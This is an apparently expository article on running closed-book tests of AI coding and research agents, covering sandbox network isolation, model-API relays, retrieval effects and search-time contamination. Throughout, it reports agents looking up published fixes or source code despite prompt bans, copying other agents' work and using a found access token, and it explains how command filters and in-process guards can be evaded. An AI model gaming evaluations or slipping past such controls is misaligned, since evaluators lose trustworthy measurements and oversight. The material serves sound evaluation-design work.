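# Testing what a language model knows without retrieval: network isolation and model-API proxies

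## What a closed-book test of an agent requires

In a closed-book test, a language model cannot look anything up. It has to answer from what training left in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), from the text it is given, or by working the answer out. Such tests are easy to run on a model that receives a question and returns a reply. They are much harder to run on an agent, a model that works through a task by running commands on a computer. Most agents depend on a model hosted on a company's servers, so the agent needs a network connection to reach it, and the same connection could let it look things up. The usual remedy is to build the agent's environment so that it can connect only to the model.

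In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding tasks, an agent has to fix bugs in open-source projects. For each task, the evaluator gives the agent a copy of the project from just before its maintainers fixed the bug, along with a user's report of the problem. After the agent edits the code, the evaluator runs tests that the agent hasn't seen to check whether the bug is fixed. However, the maintainers' own solution, called the upstream fix, is still on GitHub, where anyone can read it.

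### Four sources of a correct answer

An agent can arrive at a repair that passes the tests in several ways, and the test result doesn't distinguish between them. The model may have seen the upstream fix in training and reproduced it, or it may know the software well enough to recognise the fault immediately. Both are parametric knowledge, which is what a model can produce from its trained weights alone. The agent may instead have found the decisive clue in the supplied materials, here the code and the bug report. It may have reasoned its way to the cause by running the program, watching it fail and narrowing down the possibilities. Or it may have downloaded the upstream fix. Downloading the fix is retrieval, which means getting information during a run from outside the weights and the supplied task materials.

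In the research literature, "retrieve" can also mean recalling knowledge stored in a model's weights, which can mislead here. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked small models questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and traced how the answer forms inside the network, which they describe as the model retrieving its internal knowledge. The prompt doesn't name the continent, so the answer can only come from the weights, and no retrieval in the sense above takes place.

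The source of an answer matters because a model can do well with one source and badly with another. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used separate tests for recall from the weights, use of a search tool and faithfulness to a supplied document. Claude 4.5 Opus scored close to GPT-5 with search (73.2% against 77.7%) but far below it on recall alone (30.6% against 55.8%). The search scores alone would not have shown how much the two models differ in what they know. The tests use different questions, so the gap between a model's two scores does not measure how much search helps.

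### From reading comprehension to factual recall

The name "closed-book" comes from school exams. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) introduced the term "closed-book question answering" for a new kind of test in which the model gets only the question. In reading comprehension, the model also gets a passage that contains the answer. In open-domain question answering, it can typically search a collection of documents, as in an open-book exam.

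Roberts and his co-authors trained versions of Google's T5 model to answer questions from three existing sets without the documents that came with them. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% for a version with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for one with 11 billion. A variant of the largest model scored 61.6% after extra training on sentences with the names and dates blanked out. On Natural Questions, which come from web searches, that variant scored 35.2%, while the best system that searched documents scored 41.5%. The researchers also read 150 answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong and found that only 62% really were. So a closed-book score can understate what a model knows even when the model has no access to outside information.

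Those question sets became too easy for newer models, and in late 2024 OpenAI released a harder one, SimpleQA. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed duplicates and wrong answers and cut SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to 1,000. The best model tested without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% correctly. With tools, performance was nearly perfect, but the same questions no longer measured recall.

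A current example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It tested models on 6,000 expert-level questions across 42 topics, without documents or tools, and instructed them to answer only when confident. The best accuracy at launch was 39%. The firm has since removed the questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79%.

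That entry is labeled "Default Fallback", which is a reason to check which model produced each answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that with the earlier Claude Fable 5, the API refused any prompt that safeguards flagged, and an evaluator could choose to retry it on Claude Opus 4.8. A score that includes such retries reflects the performance of both models.

### Why a plain question needs no isolation

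None of these recall tests needs a network block. The evaluator sends one request to the model endpoint, the network address where the model receives requests, and gets one reply. The model generates that reply without a browser or command line, so it can't search for the answer.

The exception is a search that the provider itself carries out. Such a search is a provider-hosted tool, meaning that it runs on the model provider's servers, where settings on the evaluator's machine can't control it. With Anthropic's models, the evaluator has to ask for search. According to Anthropic's *web search tool* page, once a request includes the tool, Claude decides when to search and the API runs the searches. OpenAI offers a search model, gpt-5-search-api, that always consults the web before replying when called through the Chat Completions interface, so it would be a poor choice for a recall test. For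 a plain question, the evaluator can avoid provider-run search by picking an ordinary model and leaving the search tool out of the request.

### The parts of an agent run

An agent needs many model calls to repair a bug. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the model GLM-5.3-Flash on 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks. It needed between 55 and 88 calls per attempt on average, depending on the software around it.

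That software is the harness: it gives the model prompts and tools and runs its commands. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are harnesses. The last of these offers the model a single tool, a command line, while the other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files. *Agent = model + harness* is the common shorthand, which *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces to a series of engineering posts from early 2026. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a stricter definition with four conditions:

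- a loop of reasoning, action and observation
- tools that let the model perceive and change its environment
- management of what enters and leaves the model's context
- at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience

Macedo also distinguishes this kind of harness from an evaluation harness, such as the program that runs SWE-bench's tests. The agent's harness runs while the agent works, and the evaluation harness grades the work afterwards.

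The agent's commands run in a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine that isolates them from the rest of the computer. The harness sends the conversation so far to the model endpoint, and the model replies with a command, such as one to open a file. The harness runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the endpoint, and the cycle repeats. The full record of messages, commands and outputs is called the trajectory.

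Whether an agent's container needs network access depends largely on where the harness runs. The *Sandboxing* page in the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, describes a layout in which tools and agents run in the main evaluation process and only the work they send to the container, such as a shell command, runs there. Requests to the model never pass through the container, so it can run without a network, and Inspect's automatically generated configuration gives it none.

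Other evaluators put the whole harness inside the sandbox, as in *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how agents forecast world events as a simulation replays them. The agent stops working if the harness can't reach the model, so this sandbox needs exactly one outside connection, used to reach the model.

Egress is traffic that leaves the sandbox. Evaluators can restrict it with an allowlist, which permits only named destinations, or a blocklist, which permits all destinations except named ones. The sandbox's only route out is often through a relay, a trusted program that forwards the agent's model requests and nothing else. An egress proxy is a more permissive trusted program that lets the sandbox reach named sites other than the model endpoint, such as a software package server. A closed-network run can reach only the model, while an open-network run has general internet access. Evaluators check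 which kind of run they have with isolation probes, which are test connections that check whether a forbidden route fails or a permitted one works.

### Five routes for an answer

In the bug-repair task, the upstream fix can get into the agent's work by five routes.

- The sandbox's network. The agent runs a command that downloads the fix from GitHub. This is no rare temptation: in Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models did it in 71% of attempts.
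- The provider's servers. The model calls a provider-hosted search tool, and the results come back over the same connection as its ordinary replies. As UK AISI points out, taking the container off the network has no effect on a web search that runs outside it.
- Files in the sandbox. Projects keep their history in the version-control system git, and a careless copy includes changes made after the bug. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) notes that the commit with the fix is then within reach of an agent that is entirely offline.
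- Other runs. An earlier agent may have solved the same task and left its work on a machine that both share. Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DoGBench*, a benchmark for writing software documentation, found agents copying from other agents' trajectories in this way.
- The weights. The model produces the fix, or the understanding that leads to it, from its training.

A closed-book test is meant to measure what a model knows from its weights alone. Blocking the sandbox's network access does not rule out help from hosted tools, leftover files or neighbouring runs, so the evaluator has to deal with those separately. In *FutureSim*, the sandbox can contact only the model providers' endpoints, web search is off, and agents cannot see the directories of other runs. Agents do have a search tool, but it covers a supplied collection of news articles and cannot return anything dated later than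 the current day of the simulation. Because the collection is part of the task materials, searching it does not count as retrieval.

### Two uses of isolation

Some evaluators isolate an agent to measure what the model itself contributes to a task. *MarrBench* (2026) is unusually strict about this, using what it calls a "closed-book execution environment". Its agents write programs to solve classic computer vision problems in a sandbox with no network, labels, pretrained vision models or even input images. The model sees the images only as views that the host machine places in the conversation. The finished program then runs once, without the images, in a clean container with no network. Anything it outputs about an image must come from what the model saw, since the program never had access to the pixels.

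Other evaluators want to keep published answers out of a capability score. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) gives its agents a command line and Python but no internet, on the grounds that internet access would turn problems with published solutions into retrieval exercises. The bug-repair task usually belongs in this category too, because evaluators set it to find out whether the agent can repair software, not whether the model has memorised a particular patch.

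The network settings can be identical for both purposes, but the scores must be interpreted differently. An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge must account for supplied materials and reasoning, which the model can still use when the network is blocked. Recall benchmarks are designed to minimize both. Each question in the FACTS recall test targets a single fact, and Haas and colleagues classify only 3.7% of their questions as needing reasoning. A bug-repair task can't minimize reading and reasoning in this way, because they make up most of the work. Passing such a task with the network closed is therefore weak evidence that the model already knew the answer.

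A model's memory is a difficult source to control for in a capability score. If the upstream fix was in the training data, the model may reproduce it even with every network connection closed. Liu and colleagues treat exposure during the run and exposure during training as separate problems. They guard against exposure during the run by using fresh containers that can reach only the model provider. They can't prevent exposure during training with network rules, so they look for signs of it by comparing scores on tasks from before and after each model's published knowledge cutoff.

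## How much an open network changes scores

To find out what an open network adds to an agent's score, an evaluator can run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with the network open and once with it closed. The difference between the two scores is the retrieval effect:

retrieval effect = open-network score − closed-network score

An agent that passes 80% of the tasks with the network open and 65% with it closed has a retrieval effect of 15 percentage points. The effect equals (*b* − *c*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks, *b* is the number the agent passes only with the network open, and *c* is the number it passes only with the network closed, because tasks with the same result in both runs cancel out.

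The retrieval effect includes everything that network access does to a score, not just copied answers. An agent with internet access may also read a library's documentation or install a missing package, which many evaluators would consider fair. Some software also breaks offline. Liu and Han found that OpenCode downloads its file-search program on first use, so two of its search tools fail in a closed sandbox unless the evaluator installs the program beforehand. These failures would lower the closed-network score and make the retrieval effect look larger, even if the agent never looked up an answer.

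Most published figures are lookup rates, meaning the share of runs in which the agent retrieved the published solution. The lookup rate is easier to collect than the retrieval effect, but the two can differ widely because an agent may look up a solution it could have worked out, or fail even after finding the solution.

### How often agents look up the solution

The highest lookup rate comes from Liu and Han's early runs on SWE-bench Verified, before they closed the network. They searched the agents' tool calls for signs of the upstream fix, such as a hit in GitHub's search, the patch itself or the corrected file. DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the fix in 312 of 439 attempts, compared with 4 of 445 for Claude models. In 152 of those 312 attempts, the agent cited the number of the task's own bug report or pull request (a proposed change to the project's code). In 310, it edited a file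 after the lookup.

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed the faulty tasks, leaving 642. With the network open, 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs (5.0%) contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 (3.9%) downloaded the task's own repository. In an earlier test on the original 731 tasks, however, an unnamed frontier model copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, or 48% of the whole benchmark.

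Hiding a task's source doesn't reliably prevent lookups. Liu and colleagues mask each project's identity in DoGBench, the documentation benchmark. In an audit of an earlier version, agents still retrieved the source pull request in 31% of runs and copied from other agents' trajectories in another 6%.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working program and its documentation, but no source code, and asks it to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to large projects such as the database SQLite. The main runs have no internet access. For comparison, the researchers gave four models internet access but told them not to look for the source code, and had nine language-model judges review each trajectory. A majority of the judges flagged 36% of the tasks attempted by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus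 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini.

Looking up source code accounted for 79–95% of the violations among the first three models. The judges could also flag an agent for wrapping the supplied program instead of rewriting it, which requires no network access. The flagged shares are therefore slightly higher than the true lookup rates, and they do not show how much the lookups would have raised the scores.

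In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), agents could use the web, but the researchers checked manually for cheating, such as reading the pull request behind a task, and found none. Web access, through dedicated tools or the command line, made up less than 1% of tool calls. The study tested whether agents do better when a project includes a file of instructions for them. It ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new ones from less popular projects.

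The manual check is the stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 54 steps per SWE-bench task, so if just under 1% of steps were web calls, there would still be roughly one call for every two tasks, and one call can be enough to fetch a fix.

### Why the rates differ

The model clearly accounts for part of the difference. Liu and Han's audit found a rate of 71% for DeepSeek and Qwen models and under 1% for Claude models on the same benchmark. But a model family with a low rate on one benchmark can still look things up on another. Two Claude models had the highest rates in ProgramBench, even though the instructions prohibited looking for source code.

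The amount of work a lookup saves may explain some of this. An agent fixing a bug already has the project's code and often needs to change only a few lines. In ProgramBench, it has to write the whole program, and the median original has over 8,000 lines of code. Finding the source replaces nearly all of that work. However, none of these studies varied only the size of the task, so this explanation is untested.

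Longer runs also give an agent more chances to search. In ProgramBench's main runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 475 model calls per task, Claude Opus 4.6 made 260, Gemini 3 Flash 89 and GPT 5 mini 15. The models' flagged shares follow the same order. With only four models, this could be a coincidence, and a model that is more inclined to search may also be more persistent in general. GPT 5 mini's 1% flagged share may still be due more to its short runs than to a lower tendency to search.

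Answers are also easier to find for some tasks than for others. A SWE-bench task comes from a popular public project, and its bug report often leads straight to the fix. Many of the 138 new tasks in Gloaguen and colleagues' study come from niche projects, and the researchers removed the version history and the links to the original repositories. But harder-to-find answers can't explain the absence of lookups on their 300 SWE-bench tasks. Their Qwen model was older than the models in Liu and Han's audit, and the harnesses were partly different. Either difference could matter, but the two studies aren't enough to tell which does.

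Finally, the studies use different criteria for a lookup, and contacting a code host is a much looser criterion than copying a solution verbatim. Even with a written rule, the ProgramBench judges disagreed with one another on 40–57% of tasks for the three stronger models. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fetched the public documentation of the project it was supposed to rebuild. Four judges called this a violation and five didn't, so the run counted as clean. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies' lookup rates may be due only to their different criteria.

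### Why 96% against 71% is not the effect

Liu and Han also report that 96% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. (The match between this 71% pass rate and the lookup rate is a coincidence.) This difference alone does not show that fetching the fix adds 25 points.

The agents chose when to look things up, so the attempts with a lookup may differ from the others in ways that would affect the pass rate even without the lookup.

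One such difference is the model used, because the comparison pools results from several models. In Liu and Han's later offline runs on the easier tasks of SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed about 83% and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B about 70%. If a stronger model made most of the attempts with lookups and a weaker one made most of those without, a gap of up to 13 points could appear even if the lookups didn't help.

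Task difficulty could bias the 25-point estimate in either direction. Offline, Qwen3.8-27B passed 70–79% of the easier tasks but about 30–45% of the 45 hardest. If agents search mainly when they are stuck, the attempts with lookups contain more of the hard tasks, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if agents search mainly when the bug report makes the fix easy to find and those bugs also tend to be easier.

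The comparison group is also small. Only 127 of the 439 attempts did not fetch the fix, and some of these may have used the network for something else. The 71% pass rate is based on at most 127 attempts, so its sampling margin is at least 8 points either way.

Even if 25 points were the true gain from a lookup, it wouldn't be the retrieval effect, because the agents didn't look up every task. If network access makes no difference to the other tasks, then:

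retrieval effect = lookup rate × average gain per lookup

If a model looks things up on 71% of tasks and gains 25 points on those tasks, its overall score would rise by about 18 points. To measure this effect properly, the evaluator has to decide which runs get the network, preferably by running every task with and without it. Liu and Han discarded their open-network scores and reran everything offline, which was right for a study of harnesses but leaves the effect of retrieval on those models' scores unmeasured.

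### Comparing open and closed runs

The SWE-Bench Pro results come closer to measuring the effect of an open network, because the researchers blocked GitHub and rechecked the 351 tasks with copied solutions. The model solved only 237 of them, 114 fewer than before. If its results on the other tasks stayed the same, its score over all 731 tasks fell by 114/731, or about 15.6 percentage points.

In the formula above, the model copied on 48% of the tasks, and each copy added about 0.32 of a pass on average. On roughly two thirds of the tasks where it copied, it could also pass without GitHub. Counting all 351 copied solutions as passes the model could not have achieved without GitHub would therefore overestimate the effect threefold.

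The calculation assumes that nothing else changed, but the model may also have gained or lost passes on the 380 other tasks, which it leaves out, when GitHub was blocked. The calculation also starts only from tasks the model had passed, so random changes in the results can only count as losses.

Liu and Han's reruns suggest roughly how large that second error could be. When they ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash again with nothing changed, 6–8% of the easier SWE-bench Verified tasks had a different result. About half of those changes would be from pass to fail, or around 4% of all passes. At that rate, about 15 of the 351 solutions would have failed on a second attempt anyway. Subtracting them lowers the estimate from 15.6 to about 13.5 points. How often results change between runs varies by model and benchmark, so this only illustrates the size of the problem and isn't a reliable correction.

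SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark by Zheng and colleagues (2026), offers a fuller comparison because it counts changes in both directions. Dan and colleagues report that blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes, a net loss of 171 tasks. If the comparison covered all 731 public tasks, the loss is about 23 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues also hid test files that could give solutions away, so the network may account for only part of the loss.

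Claude Opus 5, by contrast, had little to gain from an open network on the repaired benchmark. With the sandbox able to reach only the model, it solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks and failed four, so an open network could have added at most 0.6 points. The 25 runs that downloaded the repository are still a problem for anyone studying how the agent reaches its solutions, but they could hardly have affected its score. The same lookup rate could matter much more on a benchmark where the model fails more often.

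Che, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of paired test described in the definition, using *GameLogicBench*, a benchmark in which agents program rules for games, such as how a character climbs steps. In 23 of the 72 tasks, the agent works inside an existing project, usually one derived from public open-source code. They ran five combinations of model and harness on these 23 tasks with the network open and compared the results with those from closed-network runs. They then searched the trajectories for web addresses, queries and commands, and inspected what came back. Four of the five combinations had retrieved the original project's source code, and all four scored higher with the network open.

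Closed-network scores on these tasks ranged from 4% to 43% across all the combinations that Che and colleagues tested, which left plenty of room for improvement. But with only 23 tasks, each one accounts for 4.3 points. If chance alone decided which condition scored higher, the open network would come out ahead in all four comparisons about one time in sixteen. The result is therefore suggestive rather than conclusive, though the researchers also found directly reused code in the trajectories they reviewed.

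Besides network access, the only difference between the two conditions was that the closed-network prompt told the agent that it had no internet access and should work from the supplied files. If this had any effect, it probably helped the closed-network runs by sparing agents some futile download attempts.

### Search-time contamination

It is usually easy to identify the answer that a software-repair agent should not fetch. This is harder for deep research agents, which answer questions by searching the web over many steps. Because they are meant to search, a higher score with search may reflect good research, but it may also reflect a web page that lists the test questions with their answers. The second case is search-time contamination, in which a search during the test returns material from the test itself.

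Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include addresses that point to a benchmark or to sites that commonly host test questions. The agent hasn't necessarily opened any of them.
- **Question-context leakage:** the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the passage it was based on, but not the answer.
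- **Explicit answer leakage:** the agent retrieves both the question and its correct answer.

The researchers detected the first level by matching the addresses against known patterns. For the second, they measured how much of the question's text appeared word for word in the retrieved page. For the third, they asked another language model whether the page revealed the answer. On one benchmark with human labels, this detector found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

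The main experiment ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an openly available agent, on six sets of medical questions. One set, HLE-149, has 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by experts. The table gives accuracy with web search off and on, the difference in points, and the share of questions for which the detector found an explicit answer.

| Question set | Search off | Search on | Retrieval effect | Explicit answer found |
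|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedQA | 89.00% | 91.28% | 2.28 | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical) | 91.96% | 94.86% | 2.90 | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.47% | 87.34% | 14.87 | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.45% | 40.61% | 12.16 | 0.9% |
| HLE-149 | 15.44% | 24.83% | 9.39 | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.15% | 76.17% | 3.02 | 3.0% |

Retrieval has similar effects on MedMCQA and MedXpertQA scores, but probably for different reasons. MedMCQA questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and appear on many exam-preparation sites. The agent found explicit answers to almost a quarter of them, and these leaks could account for much of the gain. On MedXpertQA, the detector found explicit answers for fewer than 1% of questions. Even if each of these turned a wrong answer into a right one, they would explain less than 1 point of the 12-point gain. Most of that gain must come from something else, such as ordinary research or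 leaks that the detector missed.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, with the maximum on HLE-149. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those with no metadata leakage (20.8%). It is best read as a rough indication, because it doesn't come from comparing the same questions with and without contamination, and the questions that lead an agent to benchmark sites may be easier or harder than the rest. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on the questions with metadata leakage. On HLE-149, the detector found only three explicit answers, which could add at most 2 points.

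There is much stronger evidence that agents use a leaked answer once they find it. On MedQA, the agent's provisional answer was correct 8% of the time at the step where it retrieved the answer and 90% of the time one step later. On MedMCQA, the share rose from 19% to 79%. The first number in each pair is artificially low because the researchers counted a step without a provisional answer as wrong. Even so, accuracy fell rather than rose in the step after metadata leakage on all six question sets.

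Commercial agents also find leaked answers, but the effect on their scores can be small. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. The difference was small because the system could already answer nearly all the questions from memory or by reasoning.

### Why a single pair of runs is not enough

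Those 2 points are two questions out of 100, and an agent's score can change by that much when the same test is repeated. Liu and Han measured this variation by rerunning the same model in the same harness on the same tasks. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, 13% of results changed between a typical pair of runs. Gains and losses mostly canceled out, so overall scores changed less. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

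They tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in three harnesses on 445 tasks, and the results show how misleading a single run can be. In the first run, the scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference within that run. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. An open-network run and a closed-network run could also differ by 3 points because of run-to-run variation.

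The smallest retrieval effect that a comparison can reliably detect depends on the number of tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Their calculation is for harnesses, but it also applies to network access if results vary by a similar amount. The losses of about 16 and 23 points on SWE-Bench Pro are well above 5 points. GameLogicBench's 23 tasks are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Even on all 72 tasks, scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points when Che and colleagues ran three combinations three times each.

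Random variation should turn passes into failures about as often as failures into passes, provided the score is stable overall. In SWE-Bench Pro Verified, 186 passes became failures and 15 failures became passes, which is far too lopsided for random variation.

To measure the network's effect reliably, an evaluator should run the agent at least twice with the network open and at least twice with it closed. The repeated runs show how much scores vary within each condition, and a gap between the conditions should be attributed to the network only if it is clearly larger than that variation. Everything except the network also has to stay the same, because repetition won't remove a systematic difference such as an extra sentence in one prompt.

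## Why instructions, disabled tools and command filters fall short

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets for testing how well models repair security flaws, and found that none enforces isolation at the network level. This matters little for eight of them, which serve older repair tools or only catalog flaws, and make no provision for an agent. Of the five that do involve agents, SWE-bench and MultiSWE-bench, which cover software bugs in general, leave network policy to whoever runs the agent. SEC-bench's containers allow outbound connections by default. PatchAgent and Agentless keep the agent off the internet, but only by restricting what it can do.

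An evaluator can add network isolation to a benchmark that lacks it, as Liu and Han did with SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator who leaves the network open has to rely on weaker safeguards, such as a rule in the prompt, a disabled search tool, a filter on the agent's commands, a guard inside the programs it runs, or a check of the trajectory afterwards.

### A rule in the prompt

The easiest control to add is an instruction telling the agent not to use the internet. Every connection still works, so the instruction is effective only if the model follows it, and compliance varies a lot between models. In ProgramBench, some models violated the same ban on looking for source code far more than others. Liu and Han eventually moved their restriction from the prompt to the network layer.

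*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compares written rules with an enforced one. The written rules were in a file of instructions that coding agents read when they start work on a project. The enforced rule was a gate, a program that sat between the agent and a mock web service and blocked and logged forbidden requests. Dhuri gave Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) tasks that gave them a reason to break the rules. In some tasks, the approved route to the service rejected the agent's request, while an older route marked "do not use" would have finished the job.

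Agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In another 45 runs, with no gate and a neutral file instead of the rules file, forbidden requests reached the service 7 times, and the service refused 3 of them.

These numbers don't show whether the rules file works. Because of an error in Dhuri's run script, the gate was always on in the runs with the rules file and in those with no file, so there is no record of what those agents would have done without the gate. A difference of 3 attempts to 2 is no evidence either way. One result hints at an effect, since OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs without the file, but tried to in only one of five runs with it. None of the temptations involved searching the web, so the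 rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would look up a bug fix.

The study shows more clearly that agents interpret the same text differently. One line of the rules file required a safeguard against repeated requests, and another required the agent to implement exactly what the task specified. The two lines conflicted on some tasks, which Dhuri hadn't intended. Three agents followed the task. Codex CLI followed the safeguard line, and its score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it.

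A ban on internet use may also be unclear about whether an agent can install a package or read a library's documentation. In *MemDev-Bench*, which tests whether memory of earlier tasks helps coding agents, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to settle such questions with a prompt of more than a page. It permits network use for installing a missing dependency and for contacting a service that the task requires, but prohibits documentation, tutorials, question-and-answer sites, search engines, code hosts and other AI models. This wording is much less ambiguous, but an agent that ignores it can still reach everything it prohibits, so the researchers added technical controls.

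### Switching off the search tool

Many harnesses include tools for searching the web and fetching pages, often switched on by default. Le and colleagues left these tools on in Claude Code and gave the agent a known flaw in a Go package. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web fetches in a row, the last of which retrieved the upstream fix. Eleven turns later it submitted a patch, citing that page, and passed the tests.

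Disabling a tool changes what the harness offers the model, so it works whether or not the model follows instructions. It also suits provider-hosted search tools, which closing the sandbox's network doesn't affect. But an agent that can still run arbitrary programs from the command line can run one that opens its own connection, which is why Le and colleagues warn that disabling the two web tools is not enough.

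Disabling a tool and adding a ban to the prompt can still leave a low rate of violations. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, used both measures while having Codex write SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. In each of 567 runs, the agent wrote a solver for one family of formulas, and the researchers tested it on held-back formulas. All the formulas come from a public database, and in pilot runs with internet access, the researchers found it nearly impossible to keep agents from inadvertently picking up information about the held-back ones.

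They therefore disabled Codex's web search and told the agents not to use the internet. They left the sandbox's own connection open so that agents could install packages. The container also included standard download programs.

After the runs, the researchers checked whether the agents had followed the rules. A language model read every transcript for signs of network access, aided by a script that searched the agents' commands for network-related keywords. The same model checked the submitted code for copies of existing solvers, which the rules also prohibited. A stronger model reviewed the flagged runs, and the researchers then read every run it judged to be cheating and a sample of the unflagged runs.

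The transcript check flagged four runs, or 0.7%, and the reviews confirmed all four. Three others broke only the rule against including an existing solver. The researchers reran all seven, and a second check found no further violations. The study didn't test the disabled tool and the prompt separately, so it can't show which kept the rate low, or whether this model would have stayed offline anyway.

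No agent tried to install a package, so the open connection brought no benefit. Green and colleagues conclude that full network isolation at the sandbox level would have been more robust.

Removing tools works much better if the agent has no command line. PatchAgent gives its agent only three tools, for viewing code, locating it and validating a patch. None of them accepts an arbitrary command, which leaves far fewer ways to reach the internet. However, an evaluator who wants to know how well Claude Code or Codex repairs software can't remove the command line, because that would mean testing a different agent.

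### Filtering commands and addresses

If the agent keeps its command line, the evaluator can check each command before it runs. Chen and colleagues do this in Claude Code with a hook, which is code that the harness runs before every tool call. They also disable the web tools. The hook checks the complete command and rejects it if it matches a forbidden pattern. Their rules block download commands and common Python networking calls that name a code host, a question-and-answer site, a search engine or SWE-bench itself. The agent can still install ordinary packages by name.

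Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 93.3% of 344 SWE-bench Verified tasks with open web access and 73.2% under the full set of restrictions. The margin on each figure is less than a point, so random variation does not explain the 20-point drop.

The drop can't be attributed to the filter alone, because the restrictions also include the prompt and a ban on reading the project's version history. Some of the lost passes may also have come from reading documentation rather than copying. Lookups may not have stopped altogether, so a few of the remaining passes could still rest on a retrieved fix, and only a closed-network run of the same agent would show how many. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting setup as a closed-book environment rather than a fully offline sandbox.

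A filter of this kind has two weaknesses. The first is that a command's text may not reveal what the command does. For example, a short command can run a project's tests, which may contact servers that the command doesn't mention. To catch these connections, the filter would have to analyze every program the agent runs, including any the agent has just written.

The second weakness is that a list of forbidden sites covers only the sites that someone thought of. An upstream fix usually appears first on a code host, but copies may exist on mirrors, in mailing-list archives or on blogs. The fix may also be in a later release of the software. This is a problem for an evaluator who wants package installation to work, because the server that supplies a harmless dependency may also supply a repaired version of the project under test. Chen and colleagues have separate rules against installing from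 a web address, downloading packages without installing them, and inspecting another copy of the project. These precautions are sensible, but nothing guarantees that the list is complete.

### Guards inside the running program

A guard can also run inside the programs that the agent starts and intercept their attempts to open a connection. This overcomes much of the first weakness, because the guard receives the actual destination even if the address never appeared in the agent's command. MemDev-Bench seems to include such a guard, because its rules mention one and reject any command that would switch it off.

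However, the guard runs with the same permissions as the code it is meant to restrict. It covers only programs that load it, and a program that controls its own process may be able to remove it. The rule against switching it off doesn't fully solve this, because the command filter that enforces the rule has to recognize the attempt from the command's text. A control outside the sandbox avoids the problem if the agent's commands have no authority there.

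### Disqualifying runs afterwards

Another option is to let the agent work and then disqualify any run that broke the rules, as Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) do in *1GC-7RC*. Their agents get between 40 minutes and two hours to train a small machine-learning model on a single graphics card. The prompt forbids internet access, package installation and, in six of the seven tasks, pretrained models. Afterwards, the researchers check the logs, files and record of tool calls for violations.

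The researchers don't report how many runs they disqualified. Six of the 245 runs produced no valid score, but the paper gives other reasons: three saved their models in a format that the evaluator couldn't load, two failed because of programming errors, and in one the agent refused to do the task. Either the audit found no violations or the researchers replaced the runs in which it did. Readers would need to know which to judge how well the prompt worked.

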